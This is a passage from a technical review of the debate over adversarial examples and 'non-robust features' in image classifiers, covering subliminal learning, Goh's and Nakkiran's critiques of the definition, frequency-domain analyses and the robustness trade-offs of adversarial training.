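The effect can be very strong. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a student model chose cats in 91.1% of its responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when researchers train all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. It also weakens if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differs between training and testing.

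A version with MNIST digits is closer to Wallace's clothing experiment. The teacher has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs, usually on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora repeated this 100 times with three extra outputs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), and their students classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly.

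The shared starting weights are essential. Li and colleagues tested this with a small network and obtained the following accuracies on MNIST:

| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, training only the layers that all outputs share | 73.11% |
| Same starting weights, training only the final weights of the extra outputs | 8.37% |
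| No training | 8.37% |

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let J record how quickly the extra outputs change as each weight changes. If the student starts where the teacher started and Δ is small, the student's first step is approximately proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

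Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore cannot move in the opposite direction from the teacher, and it usually moves at least slightly in the same direction. If the teacher was trained with one small step that reduced its error on digits, the student's step will tend to reduce that error too, even though the student is trained on noise.

Real training takes many steps. At each one, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, the students still learned to match the extra outputs about equally well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%.

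Neither of these two papers on the digit experiment cites Wallace or the MIT paper, and neither makes the comparison with the 2019 exchange. But subliminal learning closely resembles the copying of weights that Engstrom and colleagues ruled out. The student learns to classify digits although its training images contain no digits and its training outputs do not refer to any. If the MIT group had started its D_det students from the attacked network's initial weights, a sceptic could now argue that the students' accuracy came from this kind of copying rather than from useful features in the perturbations. The results with other architectures make that explanation very unlikely.

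Wallace's students also started from new random weights, so they did not learn subliminally either. Comparing his 91.04% directly with the 9.52% in the table would be misleading, because his student trained on digit labels, which taught it which output meant "8". The subliminal student never receives this information, so if it starts from different weights, nothing connects its digit outputs to the teacher's.

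*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason for the condition that may also explain why Wallace's students didn't need it. A student can pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs only if its internal structures are similar to the teacher's. If training on similar data doesn't produce these structures, the two networks have to start out alike. The link between a love of cats and certain numbers is presumably an accident of one model's weights, whereas most networks trained on images learn to detect edges and curves. Most networks may also learn to detect the fragile patterns in D_det, since networks with different architectures and starting weights could learn from them.

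### Does "feature distillation" concede the point?

Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of Wallace's argument by describing their own hypothesis as feature distillation. They wrote in their summary of his comment that networks can, in a broad range of settings, learn features from data that seem meaningless to people. D_det was surprising partly because a network could learn from a training set in which every label was wrong. Wallace showed that this can also happen with ordinary photographs, so it is not specific to adversarial examples.

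Under the MIT group's definition, a feature must be something that a student can learn from a teacher, and it must also predict the correct label on images that the teacher has never seen. Without the second requirement, every successful case of distillation would support the hypothesis, and the reply would be empty. Even the 32-point example would count, although its teacher had no useful features. The D_det experiment tested whether the features met the second requirement, and it could have failed, as it did when Nakkiran used non-transferring examples.

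Distillation and useful features are therefore compatible explanations of D_det. Distillation explains how information about the classes gets into images with the wrong labels, since the attack uses a trained network to put it there. It does not explain why this information helps a new network classify photographs that neither network has seen. For the information to help, the trained network must have learned something that is true of photographs in general, and the perturbations must contain some of it.

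## Goh on what a non-robust feature looks like in a linear model

The D_det experiment shows that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify real photographs, but it doesn't show what those patterns are. In his other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh tried to construct such a feature. He again used linear features, whose robustness can be calculated exactly with a short formula. He found that the MIT group's definition of useful, non-robust features also covers features whose only predictive part is robust. Nakkiran objected to the same definition on broader grounds.

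### How robust a linear feature can be

Shift the data so that the average image is zero, and let Σ be the covariance matrix. A linear feature with weights a is then

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa)

The Σ-norm in the denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, so dividing by it gives the feature a variance of one, as the definition requires.

Because f is linear, a perturbation δ changes it by the same amount on every image:

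y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. If δ is allowed, so is −δ, which means the sign of the label makes no difference. The lowest value the attacker can give aᵀδ is −ε‖a‖_*, where ‖a‖_* is the dual norm of a, the largest value of aᵀδ over all perturbations of size 1. Averaging over the data gives Goh's decomposition:

E[ inf over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

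A linear feature's robust usefulness is therefore its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. For an L2 attacker, the dual norm is the length of a, which Goh also uses in his leakage test. For an L-infinity attacker, it is the sum of the absolute values of a's weights.

In the L2 case, the penalty equals ε/s, where s is the standard deviation of the data along the direction a. Usefulness is a correlation, so it cannot exceed 1. If s is less than ε, the penalty is greater than 1, and that direction cannot be a robust feature, however well it predicts the label.

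### Trucks and frogs

Goh applied the decomposition to the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features, which are perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated with one another. He plotted each direction's usefulness against its robustness, defined here as the standard deviation of the data along it, on logarithmic scales.

Goh found no clear example of a useful, non-robust feature, which would be a strongly predictive direction in which the images hardly vary. The fine, high-frequency patterns were less robust than the others but also less useful. Some of the weak ones may still meet the formal definition, which requires a correlation "bounded away from zero" without giving a minimum. But none alone could explain how a network trained on D_det classifies photographs.

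The plot covers only one set of directions, and a linear classifier can use any mixture of them. Goh described two mixtures that are both useful and non-robust. The table shows how each works, with made-up numbers and an L2 epsilon of 0.25:

| Feature | Usefulness | Penalty | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak coordinate (standard deviation 0.1, correlation 0.1) | 0.10 | 2.50 | −2.40 |
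| Sum of 100 such coordinates | 0.71 | 1.77 | −1.06 |
| One robust coordinate (standard deviation 1, correlation 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| One useless coordinate (standard deviation 0.01, correlation 0) | 0 | 25.00 | −25.00 |
| Robust coordinate plus 100 times the useless one | 0.57 | 17.68 | −17.11 |

### Adding up weak signals

The sum of 100 weak coordinates uses an idea that Goh credits to Tsipras and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' example with 10,000 weak features uses it too. The idea works as long as the weak directions are not too correlated. On the real data, Goh took every direction below a chosen level of robustness, flipped signs where needed so that each pointed towards the positive label, and added them with equal weight.

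In the example, each coordinate leans towards the label by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the sum of 100 leans towards it by 1. If the coordinates are independent among images with the same label, the random part of the sum has a variance of 0.99. The label adds 1, so the total variance is 1.99 and the standard deviation is 1.41. This gives a usefulness of 1/1.41 = 0.71. The weight vector is 100 ones, which has length 10, so the penalty is 0.25 × 10/1.41 = 1.77.

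If the coordinates were instead uncorrelated across the whole dataset, as singular vectors are, the variance of the sum would be exactly 1. The usefulness would be 1.0 and the robust usefulness −1.5, so the conclusion would be the same.

With Gaussian noise, one weak coordinate would give the right label about 54% of the time, and the sum of the weak coordinates about 84%. An attacker could reduce the 84% to about 7% by moving each coordinate by only 0.025, a quarter of its standard deviation. Goh noted that this is close to what the MIT group meant by a non-robust feature. The information about the class is real, but each coordinate carries so little of it that an attacker can reverse all of it with small changes.

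### Contaminating a robust feature

The other mixture combines a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. In the example, each part has a standard deviation of 1 after weighting, so the mixture has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a usefulness of 0.8/1.41 = 0.57. But the weight vector has a length of about 100, which gives a penalty of 0.25 × 100/1.41 = 17.68.

The mixture of a robust coordinate and a useless one meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although only the robust coordinate is predictive. The best attack moves the useless coordinate by almost 0.25, or 25 of its standard deviations, and the robust coordinate by only 0.0025. This barely changes the information about the class, but the mixture now predicts the wrong label.

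Goh called this a flaw in the definition. Under the definition, a useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its overall correlation with the label, even if the part the attacker changes is not the part that predicts the label. The contaminated feature is in effect a World 1 bug added to a good feature, but it counts as evidence for World 2 under the definition, which therefore cannot separate the two accounts.

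### What D_det can tell apart

D_det can separate contaminated features from other non-robust features, which Goh acknowledged and found surprising. Engstrom and colleagues explained in their reply that if the attacked classifier relied on contaminated features, the attack would change only each feature's useless part. The robust part would still point to the original class, so a new network trained on D_det would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

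In a two-class version of D_det, every image gets the opposite label and a perturbation towards it. In the sum of weak signals example, each coordinate initially leans away from the new label by 0.01. The attack moves it 0.025 the other way, so it ends up leaning towards the new label by 0.015. A classifier trained on these images learns the right sign for every coordinate and classifies about 84% of unaltered images correctly.

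With the contaminated feature, the robust coordinate leans away from the new label by 0.8 before the attack and by 0.7975 after it. The useless coordinate predicts the new label almost perfectly after the attack, which moves it by 25 standard deviations. A classifier that uses only the useless coordinate will be right half the time on unaltered images, because there the coordinate is noise. If the classifier also uses the robust coordinate, it will do worse than guessing. The MIT group's network did much better than guessing, so contaminated features cannot be the whole explanation.

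Engstrom and colleagues concluded that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express, and agreed that finding a more precise definition was important future research. Ilyas and colleagues added a remark to the paper in which they credit Goh, concede that their framework may not match the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature, and say that their experiments rule out constructions like his.

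"Preclude" is too strong, because D_det shows that some of what the attack changes is predictive, but contaminated features could exist alongside the predictive ones. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations behave much as an attack on a contaminated feature would. They fool the network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the target class.

### Nakkiran's twins

Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, arguing that every distribution has non-robust features under it and that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it everywhere on the data. He wrote this in a side note without a proof, but such a counterpart is easy to construct because the definition accepts any function from images to numbers.

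A simple averaging rule solves his task with white and black squares. Every pixel value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in a white image, and between −1.1 and −0.9 in a black one. A second rule gives the same answer as the first if every value lies in one of these ranges, and the opposite answer otherwise. The two rules agree on every image the task can produce, and with 10% of the labels wrong they both have a usefulness of 0.8. But an attacker can reverse the second rule's answer by pushing one pixel value just past 1.1, so its robust usefulness is −1. A tiny change is enough because the highest of a white image's 3,072 values is usually within about 0.0001 of that limit already.

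If the noise had no limits, the twin could differ from the simple rule on a set of images that has zero probability but comes arbitrarily close to every image. Any dataset in which something predicts the label therefore has useful, non-robust features in the formal sense. This includes the squares, which Nakkiran designed to have none. We then learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has such features.

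Restricting the definition to linear features doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the useless coordinate in Goh's example is a corner pixel that is black in every image. Giving it a weight of 100 doesn't change the feature's value on any image, so the usefulness stays at 0.8, but the robust usefulness falls to −24.2.

The MIT authors do not address this objection in their reply to Nakkiran. It matters less for the D_det result, which does not depend on the definition. An artificial twin would not help the MIT group's case, because a network that learned it from perturbed images would do no better on real ones. The objection does weaken the paper's claim that standard datasets contain non-robust features, because that claim needs a stronger meaning than the formal definition gives it.

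### What a better definition would need

A better definition should include Goh's sum of weak signals and exclude the contaminated feature and the twin. Nakkiran also wanted the definition to be intrinsic, meaning that it would depend only on the geometry of the data distribution, not on the family of classifiers or a finite training set.

In the MIT group's Gaussian example, the best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ measures the spread within each class. With the numbers above, these weights are equal for the 100 weak coordinates and zero for the useless one. One could therefore count only the features that the best possible classifier uses. But nobody knows the distribution of photographs, and the best classifier is defined only where photographs occur. Elsewhere it can behave in any way, so this restriction doesn't rule out the twins.

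An earlier definition was intrinsic in roughly Nakkiran's sense. Given a dataset and a measure of distance, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) defines a robust feature as a function that changes little under perturbations but varies significantly across the data points. The paper also derives a limit on how robust any such function can be. The definition doesn't use labels, so it can identify fragile functions but not which of them are useful for a given task.

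### Limiting which functions count

One way to exclude the twins is to count only functions that a network computes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* does this by treating each unit in the second-to-last layer as a feature. But a single unit can still mix useful and useless patterns, so Goh's objection remains. This definition also makes features properties of a network instead of the data.

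*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect such mixing. Allen-Zhu and Li studied data in which each input combines a few items from a large hidden dictionary. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network adds a small "dense mixture" of many dictionary items to each neuron's weights. The mixture barely responds to any single clean input, because each input contains so few of the items, but a perturbation along it is a very effective attack. Training on more data does not remove the mixture. Adversarial training mostly cleans up the existing weights instead of replacing them.

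This resembles Goh's contaminated feature, a mostly robust direction with a fragile part added. But the fragile part is not useless in his sense, because it builds up from directions that correlate with the label on average. Real networks may therefore contain features that don't fit neatly into either of his two constructions.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found the individual features that were missing from Goh's plot. The neural tangent kernel Θ describes how a very wide network, trained in very small steps, generalises from one image to another. The architecture fixes it before training begins. The trained network's prediction then follows the kernel regression formula, and splitting the kernel matrix into its eigenvectors v_i, with eigenvalues λ_i, splits the prediction into separate features:

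f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λ_i⁻¹ Θ(x, X) v_i v_iᵀ Y

They judged each feature by its accuracy as a classifier, with and without an attack, rather than by its correlation with the label. On CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and these looked random to people. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were recognisable. One seemed to track the image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. The leading features were similar across seven kernels.

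This is the most concrete answer to Goh's question about what such features look like. The attack took only one gradient step, so some features may appear more robust than they are, but this would not explain the fragile ones. Because the features come from a formula, no one can add an artificial twin. But a feature that mixes a robust pattern with a useless one would still lose its accuracy under attack, so the test does not rule out contamination. The features also depend on the architecture and the training set, a dependence Nakkiran wanted to avoid.

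Goh's concern about the family of classifiers matters in practice, because whether a dataset has enough robust features to classify it depends on which functions one allows. Tsilivis and Kempe could not build a good robust classifier by keeping only the robust features of a kernel. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or tangent kernel of their network can resist attack on their data, although an adversarially trained two-layer network can.

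### Changing the test of usefulness

Other researchers kept a broad definition of features and changed how they measure usefulness or robustness. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), in an appendix, defines a feature as non-robust if a perturbation can make its distributions in the two classes nearly the same. Correlation only detects a difference between averages. If a feature is always 0 in one class and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, its correlation with the label is zero, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.25 cannot hide the difference. The new test recognises such a feature as robust but still counts the contaminated feature as non-robust, because an attacker can easily make its two distributions overlap.

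Li and colleagues made a larger change. They treated a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, and trained a network on the filtered images using several methods, three of which learn without labels. To measure how much the network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on top of it. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy from unfiltered images, and took the lowest ratio across the methods as the feature's usefulness. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not really useful.

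As a definition, this sets a different standard. Ordinary image classifiers learn from labels, and a pattern that helps only classifiers trained this way still leaves them open to attack. The non-robust images also came from a network trained with labels, which may favour label-based training. The low score suggests these patterns are less widely useful than visible shapes, but it does not show that they are absent from photographs.

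### Building the features into the data

Theorists can avoid the problem by choosing the features themselves. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) describe an image as a set of patches. Each class has a robust pattern u and a non-robust pattern v, and all the patterns are orthogonal. Each patch contains one of its class's two patterns plus noise. The robust pattern is strong but appears in few patches, such as those showing a cat's ears, while the non-robust pattern is about as weak as the noise but appears in many more. The attacker can replace v with another class's pattern but is too weak to replace u.

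Every fragile pattern in this model is also predictive, so contamination cannot arise. Li and Li prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network mainly learns the non-robust patterns, and that adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The mechanism is similar to Goh's sum of weak signals. Their proof requires the non-robust patterns to outweigh the robust ones when the strength of each patch is raised to at least the third power and the results are added up. With cubes, for example, 10,000 patches of strength 1 total 10,000, which outweighs the 1,000 from a single patch of strength 10. The theorem shows what would follow if photographs had this structure, but it does not provide a way to find u and v in a real photograph.

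How one divides the data into features also matters. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) considers a single predictive direction that label-preserving perturbations cannot move. After a rotation of the coordinates, each new coordinate mixes a little of this signal with irrelevant variation and can look like a separate non-robust feature.

Goh's robust direction could be spread evenly over 100 pixels, so that each pixel value is 0.1 times the robust signal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. By Goh's formula, each pixel alone then has a usefulness of 0.57 and a robust usefulness of −1.20, while their sum has a usefulness of 0.80 and a robust usefulness of 0.55. So adding up non-robust features can produce a robust one, the reverse of Goh's first construction. Finding non-robust features is therefore not enough to conclude that the underlying pattern is fragile.

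### The definition in 2026

No replacement for the 2019 definition has become standard. Crawford and colleagues kept it in 2026 and specified that the relevant features must correlate with the data distribution. Goh's contaminated feature also meets this requirement, with a correlation of 0.57. Crawford and colleagues' score based on other networks is more helpful, because if each network gives weight to different useless directions, an attack on one network's contamination will barely affect the others and will count as a bug. The score relies on separately trained networks learning the same predictive features. Crawford and colleagues expect this to fail for some architectures and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs.

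Applied work often uses a looser definition of non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class, and refers readers to the MIT paper for the formal definitions. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, in certain models, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from non-robust features. It still lists how to identify useful non-robust features as the key question.

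## Gilmer and Hendrycks on robustness beyond small perturbations

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks accepted the MIT group's main finding but thought that researchers on adversarial examples were asking too narrow a question. They saw non-robust features as one case of a principle already familiar from research on distribution shift. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, such as when the weather or camera changes. Models often fail under these shifts because they rely on superficial correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

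Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) mention an extreme example in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Researchers added a single pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, and the pixel's position indicated the label. A network trained on these images does poorly without the pixel because it never needed to learn the shapes of the digits.

On this reading, an attacker is just a source of distribution shift that picks the worst change within epsilon. Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that we should expect adversarial examples in any model that makes mistakes on noisy images. They urged researchers to test models against many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

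### Errors without an attacker

The link between noise and adversarial examples comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. It is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the classifier then gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also σ, however many pixels the image has. The distance from the original image to the boundary is therefore

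d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. The noise itself is much longer, because its length adds up over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and comes to about 5.54. So a classifier that fails on one in a hundred large random changes must also fail on a well-chosen change more than 20 times smaller.

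Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that for most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the nearest error was close to what this formula predicts. They also used a theorem about Gaussian distributions to show that no boundary can keep errors much farther from the noisy copies than a flat one does. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of those copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies but not to the clean image they came from.

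The same paper reports a failure that involved no attacker. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on photographs with heavy noise, but only 10% accurate on the publicly released copies of those noisy images, which were stored as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a model's failures in noise could come from useful non-robust features, but pointed out that most researchers had attributed such failures to a defect in the model, such as a decision boundary too close to the data. Those researchers expected better models to eliminate them along with adversarial examples.

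This is a fair answer. The formula relates the distance of the nearest error to the error rate in noise, but it doesn't explain why the network makes errors in noise. Bugs and predictive patterns could both put the boundary at that distance. D_det instead tests what the perturbation contains, and the geometry doesn't imply that a new network could learn to recognise frogs from the perturbation.

### Photographs that look grey

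Gilmer and Hendrycks also cited evidence that supports the MIT group. It comes from work by Yin and colleagues, again including Gilmer, that split images into frequency components.

Any image can be written as a sum of regular striped patterns, each with its own direction and stripe width. Broad stripes are low frequencies and carry the overall layout and large areas of colour. Stripes only a pixel or two wide are high frequencies and carry fine detail. A high-pass filter removes the broad stripes and adds the remaining ones back together. A blue sky disappears, and mostly small differences between neighbouring pixels remain, so the picture looks almost uniformly grey.

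Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered in this way. Even with severe filtering, the networks reached about 50% accuracy. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same paper scored 76.23% on unfiltered photographs. With the opposite filter, which left only simple blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

The high-pass result has an advantage over D_det as evidence that images contain predictive patterns people don't notice. Its images had no adversarial perturbations, and their labels came from ImageNet, not from a model, so Goh's worry about leaked robust features and Wallace's distillation account don't apply. The filter only removes information, so whatever the network used was already in the photographs.

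It also indicates that a deep network can combine fine patterns into a fairly good classifier, at least on ImageNet. In Goh's plot of linear features for trucks and frogs, such patterns were fragile and individually not very useful.

But the networks trained on filtered images had only these patterns to learn from. As with D_det, the result doesn't show how much a network trained on whole photographs depends on them. Yin and colleagues did not test whether attacks change these patterns, though they thought the patterns were probably related to the ones the MIT group had found.

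To print the grey images, Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to unit variance, which made the hidden patterns visible. These patterns are "imperceptible" only in the sense that they are faint, which is different from being meaningless to people at any contrast. The distinction matters for the MIT group's argument about interpretability. If a network relies on faint but recognisable outlines, an explanation could show them with the contrast turned up, but that wouldn't help with patterns that stay meaningless when amplified.

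The high-pass experiment is evidence for the first kind only. The MIT group's definition does not distinguish between the two kinds, and finding out whether people respond to adversarial perturbations at all requires experiments on people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another case of models using features that people find incomprehensible. That description goes slightly beyond the result, because the images become visible to people after rescaling.

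### What adversarial training gives up

Gilmer and Hendrycks were more critical of adversarial training, the usual remedy, arguing that it biases models towards a different set of superficial patterns rather than making them really robust.

Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one striped pattern at a time, called a Fourier basis pattern, to test images and recording the error rate for each frequency and direction. On CIFAR-10 the added pattern had an L2 length of 4, eight times the epsilon used for D_det. An ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies but somewhat increased them at the lowest ones. When the images instead had random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network again did better, making fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially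 trained one.

This predicts which everyday disturbances adversarial training should help with. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect broad patterns. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives some of the accuracies they measured, averaged over the five levels. AutoAugment is a training method that uses a varied mixture of image transformations.

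| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 76.21% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 96.35% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 94.63% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | 86.13% |

Adversarial training raised the average but lowered accuracy under fog by 17 points. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, so roughly half of the loss under fog is a general loss of accuracy rather than a particular weakness to fog.

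Adversarial training raised average accuracy but worsened the benchmark's standard score. That score divides the model's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios, scaled so that the ordinary network scores 100 and lower is better. Adversarial training scored 108. The ordinary network makes few errors under fog, so an increase from 10% to 27% there raises the ratio to 2.7, while a larger fall under glass blur, from 43% to 20%, lowers it only to 0.46.

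In their comment, Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Those figures belong to the contrast corruption. Ford and colleagues list both at the highest severity:

| Corruption, highest severity | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 85.66% | 55.29% |
| Fog | 76.58% | 44.17% |

The slip doesn't hurt their argument, because the loss under the most severe fog is slightly larger, at 32 points. The contrast result is less secure than the fog result. Averaged over all severities, the ordinary network was 92.2% accurate under reduced contrast in Ford and colleagues' paper, but 82.25% accurate in Yin and colleagues'. The adversarially trained network was 77.0% accurate in both, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by 15 points in the first paper and five in the second. The loss under fog was 17 to 18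 points in both.

The frequency explanation has limits too. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency patterns but worse at real fog, and its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. They suggest this is because photographs carry most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad patterns.

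The network trained with AutoAugment did better than the ordinary network on all but one of the corruptions, without losing accuracy on clean images. So a network can become more robust to noise without becoming worse on foggy images. But these results don't show how well the AutoAugment network withstands an attack, and training on varied images doesn't replace adversarial training if an attacker is the concern.

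### Are adversarial examples a high-frequency effect?

Yin and colleagues already had reasons to doubt that attacks work mainly through fine detail, and so that the grey photographs show roughly what attackers exploit. PGD perturbations against their ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which is more high-frequency than photographs are but not confined to fine detail. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Several researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence, since compressing or blurring an image removes fine detail. But an ordinary network is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail can use other frequencies.

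Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that which frequencies in a perturbation most influence a network's output depends on the dataset. High frequencies had the most influence on ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, while low to middle frequencies had the most influence on networks trained on ImageNet, even without adversarial training. The difference persisted with another architecture and with resized images.

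They also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. Much of the earlier work had used only CIFAR-10, which may be why the high-frequency account became popular.

This complicates Gilmer and Hendrycks's use of the grey photographs. Those photographs came from ImageNet, where the attacks that Maiya and colleagues studied work mainly at lower frequencies. The high-pass experiment shows that fine detail contains predictive patterns, but ordinary attacks on ImageNet networks probably rely largely on other patterns.

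Architecture also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred adversarial images and then restored the finer frequencies step by step. With strong blurring, convolutional networks did about equally well on adversarial and natural images. As the detail returned, their accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then dropped to zero. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on natural ones when only the low frequencies were present.

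Chen and colleagues recommend filtering out the middle and high frequencies as an effective defense for convolutional networks. The 40% accuracy they report is far below normal, which gives little reason for optimism. They also tested the filter on attacks made without it in mind, and an attacker who knew about it could restrict the perturbation to the frequencies it lets through.

Researchers disagree on how to describe even the same kind of attack. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which record both the scale of a pattern and where it occurs in the image, and found the perturbations mostly in the upper part of the low-frequency band on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The frequencies also depend on the attacker's method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds perturbations with an image-generating model, and nearly all of their energy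 is at low frequencies.

Low-frequency changes can also be hard to see. Maiya and colleagues found them imperceptible on larger images, but *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) excluded them because they were visible. The two studies used different attacks, so both may be right.

A bias towards low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compared seven networks trained with guidance from neural data with two networks deliberately biased towards low frequencies. The two biased networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the other seven but gained less robustness. The high-frequency account therefore describes at best ordinary convolutional networks on small images, and "non-robust" does not mean the same as "fine-grained".

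### Natural distribution shift

A program adds the fog in CIFAR-10-C to photographs, whereas a natural shift comes from collecting new images. Even a mild natural shift can matter. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), accuracy falls by roughly 11 to 14% on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet, although the ranking of the models stays about the same.

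*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes two measures of whether a method improves robustness. Effective robustness is how much more accurate a model is under the shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Relative robustness is how much more accurate it is under the shift than the same model trained without the method. On two tests of whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy than expected across frames, but their initial accuracy was so low that an ordinary network would still have done better.

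A larger comparison is consistent with this. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Natural robustness improved with pre-training on more data or with methods that learn without labels.

The claim that adversarial training swaps one set of superficial patterns for another has some direct support. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training with the L2 norm makes models rely more on spurious features, such as a background that happens to correlate with a class. With the L-infinity norm, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than those that define the class.

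A possible explanation comes from Goh's penalty for linear features. The L2 penalty depends on the length of the weight vector, and splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 reduces that length from 1 to 0.71. A model can therefore lower the penalty by spreading the weight over every predictive feature, including the background. The L-infinity penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1 after the split. Spreading the weight doesn't lower this penalty, so using the background helps only if its larger scale lets the model use a smaller weight.

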